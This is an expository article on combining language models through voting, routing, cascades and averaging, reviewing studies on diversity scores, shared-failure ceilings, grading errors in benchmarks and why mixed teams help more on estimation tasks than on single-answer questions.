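Machine-learning researchers had reasons to distrust diversity scores long before language models. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten of them on teams of classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. They found proven links between diversity and accuracy in some special cases, but doubted that the measures were much use for building teams in practice. Shipp and Kuncheva had earlier tested ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers, and found that only double fault and a measure of how difficulty varies across inputs correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of a majority vote.

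### What remained after controlling for accuracy

Kim reached a similar result for double fault. Across all teams of three, he correlated five scores with the vote's gain over the best member. He then repeated the analysis after removing the part of each score that the accuracies of the best and average member could predict. Three of the scores are described above, and the other two are error overlap and focal diversity. Error overlap is the share of questions both models in a pair missed, out of those that at least one of them missed. Focal diversity is high when few other members fail on the questions that a given member gets wrong.

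| Score | Correlation with gain | After controlling for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | −0.667 | +0.292 |
| Error overlap | +0.537 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity | −0.537 | +0.049 |
| Double fault | −0.449 | −0.432 |

Once Kim controlled for accuracy, four of the five correlations with the gain from voting changed sign. In the uncontrolled figures, diverse teams gained less from voting and teams with overlapping errors gained more, which would seem to favor combining models that make the same mistakes. But the teams that scored as diverse were largely those with weak members.

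The new positive correlations for strict diversity and disagreement are also weak evidence that diversity helps. Only 1.1% of the variation in strict diversity remained after controlling for accuracy. With a more flexible control, its correlation with gain shrank to 0.092, and in a smaller pool of sixteen models it disappeared. Double fault was the only one of the five scores that kept its sign throughout. Among teams of similar accuracy, those in which pairs of members were more often wrong on the same question gained less from voting.

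The relationship is modest. A correlation of −0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the remaining variation in gain, and estimates ranged from −0.18 to −0.57 depending on the questions and models. The correlation was only about −0.2 on the hardest third of the questions and almost zero among nine models from Chinese developers. Double fault also predicted poorly which teams would succeed. Given one winning and one losing team picked at random, the score, calculated on separate questions, would identify the winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures all come from an exploratory, correlational analysis, and the 4,060 teams reuse the same thirty models.

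The all-wrong rate, which Josef Chen has studied across 67 models as a limit on what ensembles can achieve, was an even weaker predictor here, with a correlation of −0.10. This is because, in the formula for a vote of three, questions that all three members get wrong don't put the vote behind its best member, which gets them wrong too. The errors that hurt the vote are those the two weaker members share on questions the best one gets right. Double fault counts some of these errors, but it also counts questions that all three get wrong.

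### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A vote among three models may be too small. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, polled fifteen models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

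The majority vote of the fifteen models scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6% and beat eleven of them. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 did better than the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail on the same questions. That is true if the vote is compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the vote was still the better choice for a user who could not have identified those four models in advance.

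They also read the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers and that only the vote fails to bring them out. The figure is not evidence for that, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. Some of the correct minority answers in the real data surely came from knowledge, but we can't distinguish them from lucky guesses using the oracle figure alone.

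The results by subject suggest another reason the vote fell short. The models ranked in largely the same order in all ten areas of law, so the stronger models were better in nearly every area. A weaker model that was best at tax law, for example, could have corrected the leaders there, but votes from models that are weaker in every area mostly dilute the leaders' votes.

### Giving each model family one vote

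If related models make the same mistakes, a designer could count them as one voter. Bugaud (2026) tried this in *Hidden Clones*, a single-author preprint, with 17 models that answer short questions about images. The models belong to eight families, and five are versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On the VQAv2 test, errors correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The gap is small, so most of the correlation would remain even if every model came from a different family. From the pattern of correlations, Bugaud estimates that the 17 models amount to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test.

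He starts with a vote in which more accurate models count for more. In family voting, the members of each family first vote among themselves, and then the families vote, again weighted by accuracy. It correctly answered 18% to 26% of the questions that the best model gets right and the ordinary weighted vote gets wrong. These questions make up 1.5% to 6.5% of each test. But family voting gives more influence to small, weak families, and it lost accuracy on easier questions. On VQAv2, it gained 26 points on 2.5% of the questions and lost 1.5 points on 47.7%, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

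| Accuracy (%) | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Family vote | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| Family vote, strong families weighted further | 87.19 | 85.27 | 64.27 |
| Softer correction for family size | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
| Learned scoring of answers | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |
| At least one model right | 95.06 | 94.18 | 83.39 |

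Giving extra weight to strong families helped on VQAv2 but not on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. The Qwen family is especially good at that, so limiting its influence reduced accuracy. A softer correction improved on the ordinary weighted vote by between 0.17 and 0.31 points on all three tests. It divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, so that each of the five Qwen models keeps about half of its weight, and it favours families with a strong member. Bugaud's most successful rule used a classifier, trained on questions with known answers, to score each candidate answer from features such as how many models and families supported it and how accurate they were. This added 2.45 points on GQA and less than 0.7 on each of the other tests.

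The choice of test made more difference than any correction for family size. The ordinary weighted vote beat the best model by 3.0 points on TextVQA and 0.4 points on VQAv2, but fell 0.2 points short on GQA. Bugaud's estimates of the number of independent voters follow the same order, with 3.6 on TextVQA, 2.9 on VQAv2 and 2.5 on GQA. Three tests are too few to establish a rule, but the TextVQA result shows that a vote of existing models can clearly beat the best of them.

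### Choosing members for the information they add

A designer can also leave redundant models out of the team. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose members by mutual information, which measures how much the models' answers together reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new information. They prove that if errors were independent, the best team of a given size would consist of the most accurate models, so choosing a less accurate model can help only when errors are correlated.

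They also calculate how far a team can get if all its members are equally accurate and equally correlated. In their model, each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all members, and each member adds its own random variation. A member fails when the combined value falls below a threshold. If α is each member's accuracy, ρ here is the correlation between these hidden values (not between the errors themselves), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the error rate of an unlimited team under the best possible combining rule is

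Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ).

If each model is 80% accurate and the correlation between models is 0.55 (the average on a medical test), the majority vote's error rate never falls below 12.8%, however many models vote.

Turkmen and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into two true-or-false questions, one proposing the correct answer and the other a wrong one. On the medical test, the five most accurate of twelve models were mostly from OpenAI, and as a team they were wrong 17.0% of the time. The researchers' method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were wrong 16.3% of the time as a team. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the error rate was 14.9% for a team of the six most accurate models and 14.1% for the six chosen by the method.

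These gains are small, and GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on only about 16.9% of the medical questions in one of the runs. The teams also had an advantage over a plain vote, because their combining rule looks up which answer was usually correct when the members gave a particular pattern of responses. The rule needs thousands of labelled questions to do this. With all thirteen models on MMLU, there are 8,192 possible patterns and only 8,000 questions to learn from, and the error rate rose to about 17%.

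A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised resemblance to the models already chosen did worse. After GPT-5-chat, it selected Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which were right only 66% and 67% of the time, and the ensemble's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Weak models often give different answers from strong ones because they are wrong more often, so the penalty favoured them, as disagreement scores do.

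### Predicting whether a second model will help

The simplest ensemble adds one model to another, and Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, another single-author preprint, works out when this helps. Each model answers every question repeatedly, so its votes can be spread over several options. A chosen weight sets how much the weaker model's votes count. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, which Ali calls rescues, and d the share that only the stronger model gets right, where the weaker model's votes can make the ensemble wrong. If p and q are the accuracies of the stronger and weaker model, then d − r = p − q. Unless the two models are equally accurate, there are therefore more answers the weaker model can spoil than answers it can rescue.

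The combined vote changes only some of these answers. If it achieves a fraction α of the possible rescues and causes a fraction γ of the possible damage, the gain over the stronger model is approximately

αr − γd.

The approximation leaves out the rare questions on which combining the votes corrects an error by both models or spoils an answer that both had right. Suppose the stronger model is right on 80% of questions, the weaker on 70%, and both on 65%. Then only the weaker model is right on 5% of questions (r), and only the stronger is right on 15% (d). The combination helps only if the share of r questions it corrects is more than three times the share of d questions it spoils. That can happen if the stronger model's votes are scattered when it is wrong and concentrated when it is right, because scattered votes are easier to overturn.

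Ali's accuracy-adjusted correlation divides the ordinary correlation between the models' right and wrong answers by the highest value that their accuracies allow. It equals

φ_adj = (P(both right) − pq) / (q(1 − p)),

which is 0.09/0.14 = 0.64 in the example. The number of possible rescues follows directly, since r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ_adj). With independent errors there would be rescues on 14% of questions, and the correlation reduces that to 5%.

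Ali tested pairs from ten open-weight models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the adjusted correlation explained 67% of the variation in gain between pairs, whereas the ordinary correlation explained at most 9% on any of his three tests. He also fitted a formula on SuperGPQA that adds the two models' accuracies. The formula's ranking of pairs by gain had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking on that test. Without refitting, the correlation was 0.51 on a second science test and 0.84 on a set of digital-forensics investigations in which the models used software tools. These predictions were better than those Donghwan Kim obtained from double fault, but Ali's task was easier in one respect, because he ranked pairs by the size of their gain while Kim tried to identify the few teams that beat their best member. Ali also had only 45 pairs to compare. A designer needs questions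 with known answers to calculate any of these quantities.

### Training a model to make scattered errors

Bugaud, Turkmen and colleagues, and Ali all work with the errors that existing models make. Baek, Estornell and colleagues (2026), in *D-FUSEr*, propose changing those errors. They consider votes over several answers to the same problem and argue that improving accuracy is not enough if the remaining mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer. Suppose two of five attempts are correct. If the three wrong answers are identical, they win the vote. If they are all different, the correct answer wins with two votes, even though accuracy is the same. Their method therefore makes wrong answers less likely to coincide. Kim cites the method as evidence that deliberately changing errors can improve a vote even when diversity scores for existing models predict little. The method depends on there being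 several possible wrong answers, so it suits open-ended mathematical problems better than yes-or-no questions, which have only one.

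## The same science questions with and without answer options

A majority vote often rejects a right answer that only a minority of the models gave. A better combining rule could recover some of those answers, but no rule that picks among the models' answers can recover one that no model gave. Josef Chen set out to measure this limit in a June 2026 preprint covering 67 models from 21 providers. In one test, models answered the same graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. For each question, at least one model chose the right option, but without options, every model failed on the same 10 of the 79 questions. He concluded that multiple-choice tests hide failures that all models share.

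He withdrew that result in September. On his web page about the study, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), he attributes nearly all the shared failures to faulty grading or to questions that nobody could answer without the options. The mathematics of the limit still holds, but the limit is much higher than he first reported.

### The most that choosing among answers can gain

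The limit applies to votes and to two other common combining rules, routers and cascades. A router sends each question to the model with the best predicted performance on it. A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the first answer looks unreliable. All three rules return an answer that some member gave. Let β be the all-wrong rate and e the error rate of the best member.

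1. When every member is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too, so the rule's accuracy is at most 1 − β.
2. The best member's accuracy is 1 − e, so the gain over it is at most (1 − β) − (1 − e) = e − β.

The first limit is the team's oracle accuracy. A rule that writes a new answer, for example by blending several drafts, could in principle exceed both.

Chen's main example was MATH-500, a set of competition math problems with free-form answers. He used the 330 problems that all 67 models had answered.

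| MATH-500, 67 models | As first graded | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that every model missed | 17 (β = 0.052) | 0 (β = 0) |
| Best model's accuracy | 83.6% | 98.8% |
| Largest possible gain, e − β | 0.164 − 0.052 = 0.112 | 0.012 − 0 = 0.012 |

Of the 17 shared failures, 16 were grading defects and one came from a truncated answer. The answer key contained entries such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any response. The best model's score rose by 15 points in the audit, which removed most of its apparent mistakes. About nine tenths of the apparent gain from a perfect router was not real.

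The corrected figures are still somewhat uncertain. If the true all-wrong rate were 0.9%, a sample of 330 problems would contain no all-wrong cases about one time in twenty. The highest-scoring of the 67 models may also owe part of its lead to luck. Josef Chen's best estimate of the gain on MATH-500 is 1.2 points, but after allowing for sampling error in both quantities, he cannot rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points.

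The June analysis had also found 13 shared failures among 298 harder mathematics problems and 5 among 63 programming-contest problems, but these disappeared too. Some of the programming problems accept several correct outputs, which the grader needed special checkers to recognise. Across all his tests, one shared failure remains, on one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions that the models had to answer directly. Raters who did not know the results judged that question ambiguous.

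### Why pairwise correlation does not reveal the all-wrong rate

Researchers usually report pairwise error correlation, which depends on how often two members fail together but does not determine how often all of them fail at once. In the earlier example of three members that are each right 80% of the time and have pairwise error correlations of zero, all three were wrong 4% of the time under one pattern of errors and 0% under the other.

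In larger teams, the difference can be dramatic. Chen uses a common-shock model, in which a fixed share of questions defeats everyone and the members otherwise err independently. If that share is 5% and each member errs on 20% of the remaining questions, the all-wrong rate for m members is

β(m) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m.

The figure is 5.76% for three members and about 5.00% for ten. Adding more members can barely lower it, because almost all of it comes from questions that every member gets wrong.

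Each member in this example has an overall error rate of 24%, and the pairwise correlation is only 0.17. The same two figures could also come from questions whose difficulty varies smoothly, with no group that every member gets wrong. The table compares how often all members are wrong on the same question. In its third column, the chance that a member fails on a given question follows a beta distribution chosen to match both the error rate and the correlation.

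| Members | Independent errors | Difficulty varies smoothly | 5% of questions defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.76% | 8.80% | 8.80% |
| 3 | 1.38% | 4.02% | 5.76% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.17% | 5.00% |

For two members, the last two columns are identical because the correlation determines how often a pair fails together. For ten members, they differ by a factor of almost thirty, so a designer who estimated the all-wrong rate from pairwise data could be badly wrong. Counting the questions that every member misses is easier and gives the rate directly.

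A faulty answer key has the same effect as a common shock, since it marks every model wrong on the same question whatever the models know. In June, Chen fitted a smooth statistical model to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500. It predicted that all the models would be wrong on 2.3% of questions, and he took the higher observed rate of 5.2% as evidence of a blind spot common to all models. His statistical reasoning was sound, but the grader caused the shared failures. He now points out that only reading the questions could reveal this.

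### Removing the answer options

The science questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions on which experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with web access. In the June analysis, 52 models answered 130 of the questions with the options shown, and at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. A panel of five models judged each answer against the reference answer by majority vote, and no model judged its own answers.

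All 18 models had usable responses to 79 questions, and all 18 were wrong on 10 of them, or 12.7%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 22%. The number of shared failures fell to 3 if one favourable judge out of five was enough to count a response as correct, and rose to 19 if all five had to agree. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% when the options were removed.

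Even with perfect grading, the comparison could not have supported the conclusion. If 52 models guess independently among four options, the probability that they all miss is 0.75⁵², or about three in ten million. So the multiple-choice version would almost certainly have produced no shared failures, even if none of the models knew any science. Removing the options removes the lucky guesses, so the all-wrong rate can rise even if the models' knowledge, and how much of it overlaps, stays the same.

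Models often favour the same wrong option, so their guesses are not independent and they can fail together on multiple-choice tests too. Teng-Ruei Chen's *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) analysed thirty responses from each of eleven open-weight models to all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, with answer options. On 5 questions, none of the 330 responses was right. If the responses were independent guesses, this would almost never happen. But the models ran at a low sampling temperature, at which a model tends to repeat its choice, so it may be fairer to count each model as a single guess. Eleven independent guesses all miss 4.2% of the time. A pool of eleven is therefore much more likely than a pool of 52 to miss a question by chance, and some of the five shared failures could still be bad luck.

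The other flaw in the June comparison was that many questions depend on their options. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check whether questions were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Both annotators accepted just 126 of the GPQA-Diamond questions. The options often show what kind of answer is expected and how precise it should be. Without that information, every model can give a reasonable answer that the grader marks wrong.

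In September, Josef Chen repeated the comparison on 54 questions that passed a screen for being answerable without options. He fixed the screen before collecting the new data. The models never all missed the same question in either format, and average accuracy changed little. Requiring all five judges to agree produced 4 shared failures. With only 54 questions, a true all-wrong rate of 5% would still produce no cases about 6% of the time.

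This corrected result is better evidence of complementary knowledge than any of the multiple-choice figures. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of fifteen models was right 98.4% of the time, but random guessing would have done as well. A model that has to write its own answer to a hard science question is unlikely to be right by luck. If at least one model was right on each of the 54 questions, then some models knew things that others in the pool did not.

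Options do make tests easier in other ways. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random choice gives 10%. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that their annotators had accepted, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across the models tested, and the best model scored 60%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots the same 150 news questions in both formats, and they scored 86.9% with five options and about 70% without. The change in Chen's September data may be smaller because his models were newer or his screen was stricter. A fall in average accuracy does not imply that models fail together, since they may miss different questions.

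### How much routers have captured

If at least one model is right on each of nearly all the questions, the remaining problem is to identify which model that is for each question. A router has to choose before seeing any answers, so even a perfect router may fall short of 1 − β. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one is right 75% of the time, but a router that can call only one is right 50% of the time, whichever it picks.

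Teng-Ruei Chen estimated this gap by using thirty responses per model to measure how likely each of the eleven models was to answer each question correctly. A router that always chose the model most likely to be right would score 82.7% on GPQA-Diamond. If the models' random draws are independent, the chance that at least one of the eleven is right is 87.8%, 5.1 points higher. The gap was 3.5 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 on GSM8K, which has easier mathematics problems. The gap exists because answers vary from run to run. Calling more models adds nothing when one model always gets a question right or no model ever does, which was the case for most questions in all three sets.

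Real routers have to predict these probabilities from the question, and their record is poor. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Many reached the same accuracy, far below an oracle's, including simple methods that look up which model did well on similar questions. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), several recent routers failed to beat the best single model, as did the commercial router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. In Josef Chen's June analysis, a router that used a question's wording and subject captured about 9% of the gap between the best model and the oracle, with a confidence interval that included zero.

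Part of the gap that routers fail to close may come from how answers are scored. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, examined 206,756 pairs of questions and models. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the apparent gain from routing was 28.9 points when responses had to match the reference answer exactly, but 15.9 points when two model judges assessed them. On the medical test MedQA, exact matching instead understated the gain, at 40.4 points compared with 50.7 by the judges. Their three trained routers learned almost nothing from the questions. Each sent nearly every question to the same small model, because that had been the right choice in 79.3% of the examples. Routers trained on random features or shuffled labels did the same.

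A cascade has an easier task, because it already has one answer when it decides whether to get another. In June, Chen tested a cascade that took five samples from GPT-5-nano, which was right on 74.8% of the questions. When the samples disagreed, it passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8, which was right on 92.1%. At equal cost, the cascade was about 12 points more accurate than passing on questions at random. When he added noise to the agreement signal until it was no better than chance, the advantage fell to about 1 point. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from detecting when the cheap model was likely to be wrong. The cascade was meant to save money by approaching the strong model's accuracy with fewer calls to it.

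Majority voting also has trouble selecting the right answer. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tracks the majority vote as up to 16 samples are added one at a time. On one set of MMLU-Pro runs, the right answer appeared among the samples 69.2% of the time but won the vote only 41.6% of the time. In about a third of the runs where it appeared but lost, it had led at some earlier point.

Designers can at least choose a pool with few shared failures. *CopRoute* (2026) builds one step by step, each time adding the model that is wrong least often on the questions that all the models already chosen get wrong. This directly lowers the all-wrong rate and, unlike many diversity scores, does not reward weak models for disagreeing. But it raises only the limit on the ensemble's accuracy, and the pool still needs a rule that can find the right answer. In Donghwan Kim's teams of three, the all-wrong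 rate did little to predict whether a vote would beat the team's best member.

### Mixed teams of similar accuracy

Chen also tested plain majority votes. He formed all 455 possible teams of three from fifteen models and compared each team's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate on a set of hard questions and 2 points less accurate on a set of easy ones. This agrees with Kim's results for teams whose members differed widely in accuracy.

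Chen then removed most of the difference in skill by using six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. He compared a mixed team of three with three separate samples from the best of the six. The errors of different models correlated at 0.42, while those of repeated samples from the best model correlated at 0.80. The formula for effective team size therefore gives about 1.6 independent members for the mixed team and 1.15 for the repeated samples.

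The mixed team was 2.7 points more accurate on average. This is some of the clearest evidence that differences between models can help a vote, because the comparison holds the number of answers constant and the other members were, if anything, weaker than the model they replaced. It also bears on an older dispute over whether to mix models or sample one repeatedly, though that dispute is mostly about blended drafts.

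The evidence is limited. Chen divided the samples between the teams in 60 different ways, and the mixed team won every time, by 1 to 5 points. But all 60 comparisons reused the same models, questions and responses, so they show little more than that the result does not depend on one lucky division. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated (0.59), the mixed team led by 2.0 points, which was also not significant. That comparison was made before the grading was audited.

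Chen's attempt to find the same pattern across many teams was also inconclusive. Among teams of similarly accurate models, those with lower correlation tended to gain more from voting, but among teams not matched for accuracy, they tended to gain less. Neither trend was significant once he accounted for the teams sharing members.

### Stronger models leave less room

The largest possible gain, e − β, cannot exceed the best model's error rate, so it shrinks as single models improve. In the June analysis, the best model scored 84.6% on GPQA-Diamond with options. At least one model answered each question correctly, so a perfect selector could have added 15.4 points. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3%, which leaves at most 3.7 points, or about seven questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one point behind. On September 1, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by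 the testing company Vals AI had three models from different developers at around 95%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

Some of the seven questions may be faulty, as many of the apparent failures on MATH-500 were. To improve on GPT-6 Astra, a team would have to gain more correct answers on the rest than it loses on the roughly 191 questions Astra already gets right. A harder task would leave more room for improvement. A designer can measure that room before building anything by grading each candidate on the same sample of questions and then reading the ones they all missed.

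## Estimating a quantity compared with finding the one right answer

An average of the members' answers can be more accurate than any one of them, whereas a rule that picks one answer can do no better than the best of them. If one agent estimates a town's population at 40,000, another estimates 60,000 and the true figure is 50,000, both are wrong but their average is exactly right. Agents that make different errors might therefore help more on tasks that call for an estimate than on tasks with one right answer.

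Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the two kinds of task in September 2026. They used Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification, which sorts group tasks by how members' contributions combine into a result.

| Type of task | How contributions combine | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | One right answer is enough, if the group recognises it | Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions |
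| Compensatory | The group averages its members' estimates | Forecasts, rough calculations |
| Additive | Every contribution adds to a total | Collecting ideas |
| Conjunctive | Every part has to succeed | Software work in which each step depends on the last |
| Discretionary | The group chooses its own rule | A coordinating agent decides whether to vote, average or delegate |

Their experiments cover disjunctive and compensatory tasks. They class a mathematics test as disjunctive when a team answers it by voting, although the team then selects the right answer only if it gets the most votes.

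### What additional copies contribute

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to thirty copies. The right-answer questions came from five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For estimation, they used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a figure nobody is likely to know, such as how long a line the people of Australia would form if they all joined hands. Estimates can be off by factors of thousands, so they measured errors in orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one ten times too low has an error of −1. The team's estimate is the geometric mean of its members' estimates, so its error is the average of their errors.

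When a question has one right answer, the vote of a team of copies converges on the model's most common answer as the team grows, because each copy draws from the same probabilities and the vote shares approach them. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a large team will almost always be right when the wrong answers are spread out so that none is as common as the right one, and almost always wrong when one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time. The accuracy of a large team therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

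In the experiments, this share was barely higher than the accuracy of one agent. On grade-school mathematics, a single agent and a vote of thirty copies both scored 34.3%, although at least one of the thirty copies was right on 54.4% of the problems. This was partly because the prompts required the answer before the explanation. Two models that reason before answering regardless of the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote of thirty. The other eleven models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points.

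Making the copies more varied did not make the vote more accurate either. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.2 to 1.0 on GPQA-Diamond. The share of questions that at least one of thirty copies got right rose from 33.3% to 47.5%, but the new right answers stayed in the minority, and the accuracy of the vote fell from 30.8% to 29.3%.

Averaging estimates from copies of one model evens out their scatter but leaves the model's bias, which is the distance between its typical estimate for a question and the truth. In the Australia problem, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B all multiplied the population by a person's arm span, but four then reported a figure about ten times smaller than their product. The geometric mean of the five estimates was about 4.5 million metres, while the reference answer was 45.7 million. When the agents saw one another's answers,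 the one that had come closest divided its result by ten to match the majority.

Let b be the model's bias on a question, σ² the variance of its estimates around their typical value, and N the number of copies. Averaged over questions,

mean squared error = mean of b² + (mean of σ²) / N.

Adding copies of an agent reduces only the error from scatter. Across the ten models in the main analysis, the typical bias was about 2.01 orders of magnitude and the typical scatter 0.75. This gives a squared error of about 4.04 + 0.56 = 4.60 for one agent and 4.04 for an unlimited number of copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute 87% of the squared error to bias, on average. Using thirty copies reduced the average size of the error only from 1.84 to 1.71 orders of magnitude.

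A model can have such biases even when its errors average close to zero. Qwen3-8B's errors averaged −0.04 because its estimates were far too high on some questions and far too low on others, and its copies repeated both kinds of mistake.

### How opposite errors cancel

Different models can reduce this bias if they err in opposite directions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that gives the exact benefit. For a team that averages its estimates,

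team's squared error = average squared error of its members − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the team's. To derive it, split each member's error into two parts, its distance from the team's estimate and the team's own error. The square of the sum is the squares of the two parts plus twice their product. Averaged over the members, the products cancel, because distances from an average sum to zero. The members' average squared error is therefore the spread plus the team's squared error.

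| Errors of the two members | Average squared error | Spread | Team's squared error | Better member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +0.6 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| +1 and −0.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| +1 and −3 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With errors of +1 and +0.6, one estimate is ten times too high and the other about four times, so their average is also too high. Changing the sign of the smaller error leaves both members as accurate as before but cuts the team's squared error from 0.64 to 0.04.

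The spread is never negative, so the team's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors. It can, however, exceed the best member's. If two agents have errors of +1 and +0.6, the team's error is +0.8, so the better agent alone would have been closer to the truth. On a single question, the average of two estimates beats the better one only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

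The identity also doesn't imply that a designer should seek as much disagreement as possible. The team with errors of +1 and −3 has by far the largest spread, but its members' average error is also much larger, and the team does no better than its best member. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeats critics' warning that the identity's terms can't vary independently, so the formula alone cannot show that making a group more varied makes it more accurate. In Donghwan Kim's voting teams, disagreement scores similarly rose when the members were weaker.

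The identity is useful in practice when nobody knows the right answer because, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a designer can calculate the spread from the estimates alone. Since the team's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that some members are far off, but close agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, since they may all have made the same mistake, as the copies did on the Australia problem.

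### Why votes lack this guarantee

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) object in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the identity, often cited to explain why ensembles work in general, holds only for squared error and a plain average. They derive similar formulas for several other measures of error, each with its own combining rule. One common measure uses the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Its combining rule is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

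When each answer is either right or wrong, whether disagreement helps depends on which members are right. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and split two to one. The vote overrules a wrong agent if the majority is right, but it overrules the only right agent if the majority is wrong. The agents disagree equally in both cases, but disagreement helps the team in the first and harms it in the second, so a vote can be less accurate than its average member. Wood and colleagues prove that no combining rule avoids this dependence on the correct answer.

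In their theory, averaging copies that differ only by chance reduces their scatter but leaves their bias unchanged, as in the Fermi problems. Members of a mixed team can have different biases, and the bias of their average is then smaller than their average bias. This reduction in bias can still be too small to make up for weaker members. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments, small neural networks disagreed with one another much more than larger ones did, but the ensemble of larger networks was better at recognising handwritten digits.

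### The same five models on both kinds of task

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested an ensemble of five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and from a different developer, on both estimation tasks and questions with one right answer. On the questions with one right answer, the ensemble's majority vote scored 39.8%, which was 7.8 percentage points above its average member but 2.5 points below its best.

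On the Fermi problems, the same team did better than any of its members, with an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best member and 1.95 for the average one. Adding copies of a single model did not match this. Five copies of any one of these models had an error of at least 1.70, and thirty copies of Qwen3-14B, the most accurate larger model on these problems, had an error of 1.57. The mixed team's estimates were still off by a factor of about 28 on average, and the true figure is higher because the study counted any error above three orders of magnitude as three.

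Choosing which models vote did not make the vote more accurate than the best single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič formed all 56 possible teams of five from the eight strongest models, picked the team that did best on half of the questions, and tested it on the other half. The chosen team scored 83.2%, which was 22 points above its average member. But its strongest member, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% and outscored the team in all ten random splits of the questions.

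Mixing helped with estimates because the models' biases coincided only partly. Over pairs of the ten models, the biases had an average correlation of 0.63. A short calculation shows how much accuracy a designer can give up at that level. Suppose the errors of two models average to zero over many questions and have correlation r, and the weaker model's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) is k times the better model's. Averaging the two then beats the better model if

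k² + 2rk < 3.

If two models' errors have a correlation of r = 0.63, averaging their estimates is more accurate than using the better model alone as long as the weaker model's typical error is no more than about 21% larger. With uncorrelated errors, the weaker model's typical error can be up to 73% larger. If the two models are equally accurate, averaging helps at any correlation below 1.

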